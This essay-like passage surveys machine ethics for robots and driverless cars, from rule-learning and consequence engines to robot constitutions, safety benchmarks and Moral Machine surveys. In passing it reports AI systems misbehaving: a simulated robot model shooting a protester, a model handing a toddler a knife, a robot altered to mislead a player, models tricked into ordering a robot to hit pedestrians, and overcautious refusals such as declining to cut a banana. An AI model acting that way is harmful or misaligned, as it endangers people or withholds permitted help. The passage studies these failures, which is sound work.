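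In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe a test on a common medical dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment, and the doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The doctor has three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm and do the patient good. The input is a score for each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong satisfaction.

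In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The patient understands that complications may follow, though probably not severe ones. The scores are:

| Option | Respect autonomy | Prevent harm | Do good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The sums show why the problem is hard, although they are not part of the Andersons' method. Trying again gets the higher total, but medical ethicists would accept the refusal. The computer therefore has to find another way of combining the scores that matches the ethicists' answers.

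The dilemma has 18 possible sets of scores. The Andersons gave the computer the correct answers for four of them, and it produced a rule that was also correct for the other 14. Under this rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The +2 in the table means that the decision is fully autonomous, so the doctor accepts it. If the patient had refused out of an irrational fear, accepting would score only +1 for autonomy, and the expected harm would justify challenging the refusal.

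Anderson and Anderson believed that nobody had stated this rule before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought. The result is neat, but the problem was very small. "Correct" here means agreement with answers that the Andersons took from a published discussion of similar cases. They chose medicine partly because medical ethicists agree with each other more than ethicists in other fields do.

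They then put the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. The Andersons' Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* explains how it works. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how long it would take for that harm to occur or that good to be lost. The robot recalculates its duty scores as time passes. It reminds the patient once that becomes preferable to staying silent, and emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. It would therefore email the doctor much sooner about a missed dose of a vital drug than about a missed vitamin pill.

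Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other subjects, including driving. Their question was when an automated system should take over from a human driver. They scored each option on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. In one case, a bale of hay lies in the lane, the driver cannot change lanes, and another vehicle is so close behind that it will hit the car if the driver brakes suddenly. The driver starts to brake, and the preferred answer is for the system to take control:

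| Option | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect autonomy | Speed limit | Prevent harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Leave it to the driver | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Difference | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |

The program learns from the differences, starting with a rule under which any option counts as better than any other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule no longer allows any wrong answers. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

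Replacing the hay with a dog would leave every score unchanged, because none of the five duties concerns animals. GenEth can detect such gaps, but it would find this one only if someone entered a case involving an animal. If ethicists gave opposite answers for the hay and the dog, the program would detect identical scores with different verdicts and prompt them for a feature that separates the cases. They could then add a duty to prevent harm to animals.

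The driving example also shows that a rule learned from a few cases can contradict itself. After four cases, one clause of the learned rule favors any option that is better at staying in lane, and another favors any option that is better at preventing collisions. If the driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian whom the system would hit by keeping to its lane, the system should take control under the first clause but not under the second. More cases would correct this, but there are about 10,000 possible combinations of differences on the five duties, compared with 18 sets of scores in the medical problem.

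### The objection that the method rests on intuition

The computer generalises from ethicists' verdicts, so its rule can be no better than those verdicts. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim argue that moral intuitions are inconsistent and change with details that should not matter, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence for this last claim is weaker. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite looked at whether ethicists act according to their beliefs and did not test their intuitions directly.

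The Andersons answer that people gain expertise from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters", a phrase Hooker and Kim quote. The Andersons also point to moral questions that were once contentious and now have a widely accepted answer, such as whether slavery is wrong. Where ethicists still disagree, a system of scored duties can show whether they differ about the facts of a case or about the weight of a duty. If they cannot agree at all, machines should not do that kind of work.

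Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is true of a car 12 metres from a dog. The Andersons could answer that the time to abstain is before the car goes on the road. But if ethicists disagree about dogs and parked cars, the Andersons' policy would keep driverless cars off any street where dogs run loose, even those that would be safer for people than human drivers.

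Hooker and Kim also object that the score a duty needs depends on how many people would benefit from violating it. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, respect for the manager's autonomy must count for more than 10,000 to prevent this, but a score of 2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. The objection assumes that the system adds up scores across people. The rule learned in the medical case uses thresholds instead of adding scores, so the objection might not apply to it. However, its scale stops at 2, so it cannot distinguish harm to one person from the same harm to 10,000.

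Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules by testing whether a person's reasons are consistent. Someone who steals a watch because they can get away with it has to accept that everyone with the same reasons would steal one too. Shops would then lock their watches away, and nobody could get away with it. The test works well for cheating but seems to leave the dog case open. Every car could brake for dogs, or every car could hit parked cars to spare them, and neither rule would defeat its own purpose.

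### Robots that simulate what will happen

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. The input is the position and direction of everyone nearby. The robot lists its possible actions, simulates each one, and scores the danger to itself and to the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a person is walking towards a hole:

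| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If every action leaves the human equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves right and bumps into the person, which matches part of Asimov's First Law.

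The researchers tested this with small wheeled robots. A second robot stood in for the human, and the hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Twice a second, the engine could simulate about 30 actions, each 10 seconds ahead. On its own, the first robot avoided the hole in every run. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first robot intercepted it every time.

The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14 (42%). In those 14 runs, it had enough time to save one, but it set off towards one robot, turned almost immediately towards the other, and reached neither in time. In the 3 runs where it saved both, small chance differences let it reach the first robot early.

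This happened because the engine started afresh every half second and nothing committed it to its last choice. Clarke's remedy for this kind of deadlock was to choose arbitrarily. Winfield deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, children over adults, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule such as "finish the rescue you have started", which favours nobody and would probably have saved at least one robot in most of the 14 failures.

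A car would need a much faster simulation engine. At 50 km/h it covers about 7 metres in the half second that one round of simulation takes, which would leave only 5 of its 12 metres.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, turned the idea into an "ethical layer", a separate program that checks what the robot's ordinary software is about to do. One part generates alternatives, another predicts their results and a third evaluates them. Because the layer is separate, engineers can inspect it without examining the rest of the software. The design also has a part that explains the robot's choices to people, but the researchers did not build it for these trials.

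They used two Nao robots, one of which played the human, to test whether the layer followed the priority order of Asimov's laws, and it did in all four experiments. Without orders, the other robot avoided a dangerous spot, but it went there when ordered to. It also blocked the human from walking into danger. When it had orders to go somewhere else, it blocked the human first and then carried out the order.

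A fifth set-up, with two people walking towards two dangerous spots, produced a surprise. The robot saved the slower one, who was further from danger, when the sensible course would have been to stop the faster one first and then try to reach the other. The reason lies in the score. For a person who ends up d metres from the danger, the layer calculates

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

which is close to 0 at the dangerous spot and close to 1 from about 0.7 metres away. The robot adds up the scores for both people and picks the single action with the highest total. Suppose, with invented distances, that it can stop the fast walker 0.3 metres from danger or the slow one 1 metre away, and that the other person reaches the danger. Stopping the fast walker scores 0.62 + 0.08 = 0.70, and stopping the slow one scores 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08. The robot therefore goes to the person who needs help less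 urgently. A plan to save one and then the other never enters the comparison, because the layer considers one action at a time.

Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this, although they wrote the one-line formula themselves. They suggested formal verification, which means checking mathematically what a program can do. That would help if someone had already specified that the robot should go to the most urgent case first, but here they noticed the problem only by adding a second person. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they also found that changing one line of code turned a robot that helped a player in a game into one that competed with the player or deliberately misled them.

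Winfield argued in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that the hole robot was an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, even though its rules were fixed and it could not justify its decisions. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would presumably disagree, because the robot picks the best number from a table.

These trials are now about a decade old and used slow robots in tiny environments. Researchers are still working on machines whose ethical rules can be checked. In December 2026, Robohub featured a tutorial at the University of Manchester called Formal Ethical Agents and Robots. Recent driving planners, such as the one Tolksdorf and colleagues tested in 2026, also predict and compare the results of several actions, though Winfield's robots may not have influenced them.

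### A decision tree for the dog case

A short tree for the dog case could look like this. The limits in it are invented.

| Question | If no | If yes | What somebody has already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will the car hit the object even if it brakes hard? | Brake and stop | Question 2 | How fast to drive on this street |
| 2. Could it be a person? | Question 3 | Use the rules for people | How small a chance still counts as "could" |
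| 3. Is it an animal worth protecting? | Brake | Question 4 | Which animals count |
| 4. Can the car steer clear and add no more than 10 in a million to the risk that a person dies? | Brake | Question 5 | The tolerance for human risk |
| 5. Would that add no more than $10,000 of damage? | Brake | Steer clear | How much property to give up for a dog |

Braking doesn't save the dog, so the car reaches question 4. Compared with braking, hitting the parked car adds 9 in a million to the human risk and entering the oncoming lane adds 199 in a million, so only hitting the parked car is within the risk tolerance. Doing so adds $8,500 of damage, which is within the damage limit, so the car steers into the parked car. With a tolerance of 8 in a million or a damage limit of $8,000, it would brake instead.

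The tree is easier to read than a formula, but it needs the same tolerance as a ranking and a figure much like a price for a dog. Mistakes in it can also be hard to notice. Someone who values a dog at $10,000 might enter that figure as the limit in question 5. But braking has only a 0.6 probability of killing the dog, so steering clear is worth 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000. The limit should therefore be $6,000, and the car should brake.

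The other two designs need these decisions as well. The rule in Winfield's hole robot strictly ranks people first and the robot second, so a car following it would brake. The later ethical layer intervenes only if the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2. If the score were a person's chance of survival, the three options would differ by at most 0.0002, so the layer would never intervene and the car would do whatever its ordinary software had planned, even if that meant entering the oncoming lane. The Andersons' method would need ethicists to say whether a dog's life is worth an extra nine-in-a-million risk to a person. It would also need a scale of whole numbers fine enough to distinguish that risk from one 20 times as large.

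## Rules in plain language and preferences learned from data

Bendel, the Andersons and Winfield each had to turn moral ideas into questions, scores or formulas before a machine could use them. Some robots now receive their rules in plain language, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) works out what the rules require in the robot's current situation. Many driving systems instead learn from examples, and contain no written rule or formula for how to weigh harm to a dog against damage to the car.

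### The AutoRT rules

Google DeepMind gave written rules, called a "robot constitution", to a fleet of one-armed robots that looked for things to do in four office buildings. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months.

Three of the rules adapt Asimov's laws. The researchers dropped the clause about harm through inaction and ranked the robot's own survival above obedience because people might ask for tasks that would damage it. Other rules forbid tasks "involving humans, animals or living things" and contact with sharp or electrical objects. The rest cover the robot's physical limits. It has one arm and should not lift anything heavier than a book.

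The robot applies the rules in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, describes the scene and lists objects in it.
2. A language model receives the rules and the description, and proposes tasks.
3. A language model receives the rules again and checks each task. It either assigns the task to a human operator or one of two automatic controllers, or rejects it and gives a reason.
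4. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random.

The rule about animals is a ban, so it avoids any trade-off. This works for an office robot, which can leave a cat alone and do something else, but not for a car already heading for a dog.

Even a ban needs interpreting. The rule as worded forbids watering a plant, because a plant is a living thing. But the prompt for the third step also includes sample answers for the model to imitate, and one of them accepts a request to pour a kettle into a plant and passes it to a human operator. Someone who read only the rules would expect that request to be refused.

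In an ordinary sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 should have been rejected. The check caught 17 of them and also threw out 28 acceptable tasks. Human operators stopped the 14 bad ones that got through. Ahn and colleagues then set up five harder scenes, with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and removed the rules from one or both steps:

| Where the prompts included the rules | Tasks that were safe and feasible |
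|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Checking only | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Proposing only | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The samples are small, but the written rules clearly changed what the robots set out to do. Even with the rules in both places, one task in six was still unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that putting rules in a prompt can't guarantee the robots will follow them, and they also relied on force limits, an emergency stop button and human supervisors.

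### Generating a constitution from pictures

In 2009, roboticists explained that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English: "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, quote this remark and point out that a designer can now simply put the English into a prompt. Their own interest was in where the rules should come from. Instead of starting with general laws, they had models write many specific rules and then combine them:

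1. The process starts with an ordinary picture of a home or office.
2. A model proposes a change that makes the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The model writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One example is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. A merging step goes through the rules one by one. It adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
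5. An optional amending step looks for a situation that breaks a rule, rewrites the rule to cope with it, and repeats.

The researchers also applied the amending step to Asimov's First Law. A robot that may not injure a human being might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm instead. This is sensible, but it replaces a ban with a rule that requires weighing harms against each other and doesn't specify how much each one counts.

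The generated constitutions rank animals differently. One with 64 rules first prioritizes the safety and well-being of "humans and other living beings", which puts the dog in the same tier as the driver. Respect for property comes in rule 12. Another, with 128 rules inspired by science fiction, begins by putting humans above all other goals. In the dog case, the science-fiction version favors braking. The 64-rule version doesn't settle the choice, because hitting the parked car is better for the dog but slightly worse for people. Neither opening rule quantifies risk. Sermanet and colleagues intended these texts for research only, and want people to review and edit any constitution before a robot uses it.

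### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

To compare constitutions, the researchers built ASIMOV, a set of test questions made from the edited pictures, American hospital injury reports, and invented dilemmas. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on. The model must decide whether the instruction violates the constitution in its prompt or, if the prompt has no constitution, whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements, and guessing gives about 50%.

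The researchers tested 339 constitutions on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran a hostile version, in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad but to stick strictly to its constitution. Some of the results were:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
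| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 science-fiction rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Nearly all of the gain from 58.6% to the best average, 84.3%, comes from the hostile version. In normal use, the longest constitution scored about four points higher than no constitution, and the three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. A well-behaved model already gives most of the answers people want. The hostile comparison also favours constitutions, since a model without one has no rules to stick to. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this model was also asked a vaguer question.

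They attribute the better results of long constitutions to their specific rules, which leave less to the model's own values. A model can apply "Do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of good and bad. But a constitution of 298,000 characters is about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, and few officials would check all of it. The 32 science-fiction rules scored only two points lower on average, at about a twenty-fourth of the length.

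Other researchers had tricked a model into ordering a self-driving robot to do things like hit a pedestrian or drive off a bridge. In one test, Sermanet and colleagues gave seven such cases to a separate checking model. It caught all seven with the best constitutions, but also without a constitution when prompted to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. With an extended version of Asimov's laws, it caught five.

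*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor to the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests other skills. Some of its prompts state physical limits. In one, the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms between 10 and 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. The model then has to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models of September 2025 broke such limits in 39 to 75% of cases. The rules are explicit, but the model has to judge an object's weight by looking at it. Models did better when they reasoned longer before answering.

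*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain. In November 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests resistance to manipulation (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). None of these successors is a new constitution. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists reasoning about safety before acting as one layer of protection, with collision avoidance and other physical safeguards beneath it. Google DeepMind's public summary, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes similar layers but doesn't mention a constitution, so readers can't tell from it what written rules, if any, the current robots follow.

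### How a learned system acquires a trade-off

In 1982, I. J. Good suggested that a machine might learn its ethics from examples, which is close to how many driving systems now learn to drive. Suppose a company records human drivers and trains a network to copy them, so that the network can also learn from them how to trade off people, animals and property. To avoid teaching it to crash, the engineers delete every recording that ends in a collision. That removes everybody who steered into a parked car and most of those who braked and hit a dog. Most drivers who swerved into the oncoming lane stay in the data, because the lane was usually clear. The network could therefore learn to swerve into the oncoming lane, the most dangerous option for people, although nobody at the company chose it. The engineers could put the crashes back in, but they would then need a way to mark which are worse.

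One way is a reward, a score that training tries to raise. Suppose the engineers subtract 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 1 for hitting any other object and 0.1 for crossing the centre line. The dog counts as an object, and one in 20 swerves into the oncoming lane ends in a collision. Assuming the car always hits the dog if it brakes, the expected penalties are:

- Brake in lane: 1
- Steer into the parked car: 10
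- Steer into the oncoming lane: 0.1 + (0.05 × 10) = 0.6

Training would favour steering into the oncoming lane. If passengers then complained that the car wandered over the line, the engineers might raise the penalty for crossing it to 0.6. The total penalty for the oncoming lane would then be 1.1, and the car would brake. The engineers would have made the change to tidy up the car's driving, but it would also protect people in the other lane and kill dogs.

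A planner that compares possible paths can apply the same penalties directly when it chooses one. An engineer can then look up the penalties and repeat the calculation, even if nobody thought of them as moral rules. A trained network is harder to check because it may not behave as the penalties imply, especially in situations that were rare in training.

Engineers can also have a model learn the reward itself. Sermanet and colleagues describe the usual method, which researchers have applied to driving as well as to chatbots. People compare pairs of outcomes, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the machine trains to score well on that model. A common formula for the prediction is

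P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two outcomes. If 60% of people prefer braking to hitting the parked car, the formula gives a difference in reward of about 0.4. If 99% prefer missing an empty dustbin to hitting it, the difference is about 4.6. The dustbin gets a gap more than ten times as large because people agree about it, although much less is at stake. Asking people to compare the dustbin with the dog would help to correct this, but somebody has to think of asking.

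### Measuring a trade-off from outside

If nobody can read a trade-off in the software, researchers can give the system test cases and see what it chooses. Many have tested language models with dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), one of the larger comparisons, uses 10,000 generated scenarios that vary nine factors, including humans versus pets, young versus old, and swerving versus staying on course. Models that reason at length before answering were tested on only the first 5,000 because they are slower.

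For each factor, the researchers estimate how much changing it alone alters the probability that the model spares someone. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) uses the same measure, and a positive number for species means a preference for humans over pets. A model that spared the humans 90% of the time and the pets 10% would score 0.8. A model's nine scores form a list, and its distance from people is

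D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

where each m is the model's score on a factor and each h is the average human score.

A small distance means that the model resembles people overall, but it can hide a difference in how the model treats animals. A distance of 0.4 could come from a model that matches people exactly on eight factors and falls 0.4 short on species, or from one that is off by 0.13 on all nine. Only the first would treat pets very differently from the way people do.

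A more basic limitation for the dog case is that the deaths in these dilemmas are certain. A car that ranked people strictly above dogs would always spare one person over one dog, and so would a car that valued a person at $14 million and a dog at $10,000. Both would get the same top score on species in such pairs. In the dog case, however, the first car would brake and the second would swerve into oncoming traffic.

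Refusals are another difficulty. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that in initial trials of the dilemmas, models often declined to answer because of their built-in safety mechanisms.

Varying the risk to find the point at which the choice changes would be more informative. Suppose that property damage is equal, braking has a 0.6 chance of killing the dog, and a system swerves as long as this adds no more than 20 in a million to the risk of a human death. The system then treats a dog's life as worth 0.00002 ÷ 0.6, or about one thirty-thousandth of a person's. If a person's life is valued at $14 million, the dog's is worth about $470. An inspector could run this test on a trained car in simulation without seeing its code, provided the car detects the dog.

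*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to this than the Moral Machine does. It tests whether language models in charge of a farm vehicle will accept a cost to avoid killing animals. Across 7,201 decisions by nine models, the share of animals run over ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. Wild animals fared worse than farm animals, which *HarvestBench* interprets as a sign that the models were protecting assets more than showing compassion. That is plausible, and pricing a dog by what its owner would pay has a similar effect.

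The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. When the researchers removed the references to moral behaviour, models almost always ran the animals over. Adding four sentences about how the machine works was enough to override the moral instructions. Such a measurement therefore applies to a model together with its prompt.

Models' choices can also harm people. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), five models steered a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance, although its only task was to deliver a package. Its choice varied between runs of the same scene. Three of the five models never shot anyone.

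Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it act. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. When the situations were presented in writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often robots would fail in a real home. Still, the results are a reason not to certify a car based on its written answers to Moral Machine questions.

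### Is a rule still explicit if a model interprets it?

A robot constitution is a set of written rules that people can read without knowing how to program and that an operator can change quickly. One of the generated rules prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues note that this would severely limit most robots but might suit a healthcare establishment, and each operator can keep or delete it. They also argue that a shared text gives different models a common standard, and that a model can cite the rule behind a refusal, which gives people something specific to dispute.

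Defenders can add that laws need interpretation too. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a car to consider the importance of different legal interests without defining importance, yet people still regard it as a written rule. Hardly any law would count as explicit if its text had to settle every application.

Readers can't work out from a constitution what the robot will do. In a live demonstration, a model with a camera refused to let someone cut a banana, citing a rule about fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, because of the rule "I should avoid harming living things". Sermanet and colleagues count the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. Few people reading the rules would have predicted these verdicts, and replacing the model could change them even if the constitution stayed the same.

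The comparison with law is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Courts publish their reasons, and later courts are expected to follow them or explain why not. A language model interprets the text from scratch each time, and its stated reason may not be what produced the answer. In *HarvestBench*, four sentences about a vehicle's machinery also cancelled a duty to spare animals, an effect lawyers wouldn't expect such sentences to have.

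A constitution is therefore easy to read and change, but people can check how the robot applies it only by testing the robot. This problem is more serious when the wording leaves more open. "Minimise harm" leaves the whole trade-off to the model, whereas "To spare an animal, add no more than 10 in a million to the risk that a person dies" requires the model only to recognise the animal and estimate the risk. A designer could also have the model identify the animal while ordinary code applies the limit. The moral part of the rule would then be as explicit as a published tolerance, though the model could still make mistakes in recognising animals.

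The car in the dog case also has less than a second to act, and a long constitution slows a model's answer. Smaller models are faster, but Jindal and colleagues found that they were generally worse at judging physical danger. It may be more practical to use the written rules during training. In a method called constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises answers according to a list of principles, and the results become training data. Used for driving, this method would base the car's learned preference on written rules. The published text would describe how the company taught the car, but an inspector would still need to test at what level of risk the car stops swerving for a dog, and repeat the test after each software update.

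## How much an animal should count

Every rule described so far requires someone to give the dog a rank, a price or a weight. Designers could base this on public opinion, moral argument or the law. Researchers have collected millions of opinions, though mostly on simpler questions than the dog case.

### What people choose

The largest collection of decisions comes from the Moral Machine, the online experiment that *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* uses as its human baseline. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the website chose whether a driverless car would stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five members.

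The dilemmas came in sessions of 13, and two in each session were choices between people and pets (dogs or cats). That suggests about six million such choices. The software also randomly varied which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

The preference for people over pets was the strongest of the nine that the experiment measured. For comparison, the preference for the young over the elderly was 0.49 on the scale described earlier, so users spared the young about 75% of the time. On the published chart, the preference for people over pets is between 0.49 and 0.8, so users spared the people between 75% and 90% of the time.

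A user who strictly ranked people above pets would have spared the people every time. Some users who spared the pets were probably following another rule, such as never swerving or always hitting the jaywalkers. Others may have valued some animals above some people. When the researchers compared characters who appeared alone, users spared dogs more often than criminals, and spared cats least of all.

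The preference for people over pets also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by their answers. The preference was much weaker in the "Southern" cluster, which contains Latin America and some countries with French influence, than in the other two. This difference is measured relative to how much countries vary, so it doesn't mean that people there would sacrifice a person for a pet. Within countries, more religious users were slightly more inclined to spare people.

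The sample was huge but self-selected. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive, although they think the sample resembles the internet users who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. They also note that the German Ethics Commission ranks people above animals, as participants did.

### Choices from the driver's seat

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes a smaller experiment, in which 105 participants wore a headset and drove a virtual car along a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane. The participants could not brake, but they could choose a lane with the arrow keys. The 17 obstacles included people, animals, objects and groups. Participants had four seconds to choose in one set of trials and one second in another, which is slightly longer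 than the 0.86 seconds in the dog case.

The researchers wanted to know whether a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life", could predict drivers' choices. Their model uses the same formula as a reward model, with the obstacles' values in place of the rewards, and makes small adjustments for the starting lane and any preference for left or right. In the four-second trials, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, a difference of 0.64. From this difference, the model predicts that drivers would spare the boy rather than the man about 65% of the time.

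This simple model predicted 91.6% of the four-second choices correctly. A more complicated model, with a separate number for every pair of obstacles, predicted 89.3%. It also ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat. This circular ranking is probably due to chance, because there were only 909 trials for 153 pairs, or about six per pair.

Among the animals, the dog had the highest value, above livestock and wild animals such as the goat, the boar and the deer. Sütfeld and colleagues treat this as a hint, rather than the clear pattern that the Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?* reported, because a simpler statistical model explained the choices nearly as well. It gave every animal the same value and predicted 91.2% of the choices, almost as many as the model with separate values, with far fewer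 numbers to estimate. The dog was also the only common pet in the experiment, and the researchers used just one computer model of each animal, so the dog's particular appearance may have raised its value.

Drivers chose less reliably when they had less time. When one lane was empty, they still hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of the four-second trials and 12% of the one-second trials. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that this supports letting software decide when there is very little time. They also suggest that a value-of-life scale could be used when the probabilities are very different, such as when weighing a dog's near-certain death against a 5% risk of injuring a person.

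To decide how much risk to accept, a car would need the ratio between the value of a person and the value of a dog. The scale can't provide that ratio as it stands. The gap between two values measures how consistently people choose one obstacle over the other, not how much worse it would be to hit one than the other. The zero point is also arbitrary, so adding 5 to every value would change the ratio but leave all the predictions unchanged. Researchers could find the ratio only by varying the risks.

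Later work supports parts of these results. *How does the method change what we measure?* found that people made largely the same choices in virtual reality as in written surveys. Recent studies add little on animals, however. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* reused the Moral Machine's original pictures to measure brain responses when an AI's choice differed from the participant's own. Other recent surveys concentrate on choices between people, so the finding that people favor saving humans over pets still rests mainly on the original data.

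### Objections to the surveys

A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. Someone who leans slightly towards the person and someone who would never sacrifice a person for any number of dogs click on the same picture. The pictures also leave out risk, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge, and assume that the car identifies every character correctly.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that the question of which outcome is worse can't be separated from the question of risk, borrowing an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. Building a sports stadium carries a small risk that a worker dies, but nobody decides whether to build it by asking if an evening's entertainment is worth a life. The difficult question is how much to spend on safety, and ranking deaths against entertainment doesn't answer it. Similarly, almost everyone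 can agree that a person's death is worse than a dog's and still disagree about whether to accept an extra risk of nine in a million to save the dog.

When surveys mention risk, people often prefer a simple default. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this produced the best result. In the dog case, that policy would probably kill the dog. But the participants may have been thinking of danger to people, so the survey is weak evidence that they considered a dog and chose not to save it.

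Another objection is that the Moral Machine never let users ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some participants in the United States and Britain that option. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. The wording may have raised the second figure, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. In a second study with more neutral wording, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

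Bigman and Gray did not ask about animals. In a published reply to them, the Moral Machine's researchers analysed answers from 585,531 users who had set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Many users chose the midpoint for gender and fitness, but most favoured people over pets, as did most of those who had moved that slider. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result. Even so, Bigman and Gray's objection seems much weaker for species than for gender or social status.

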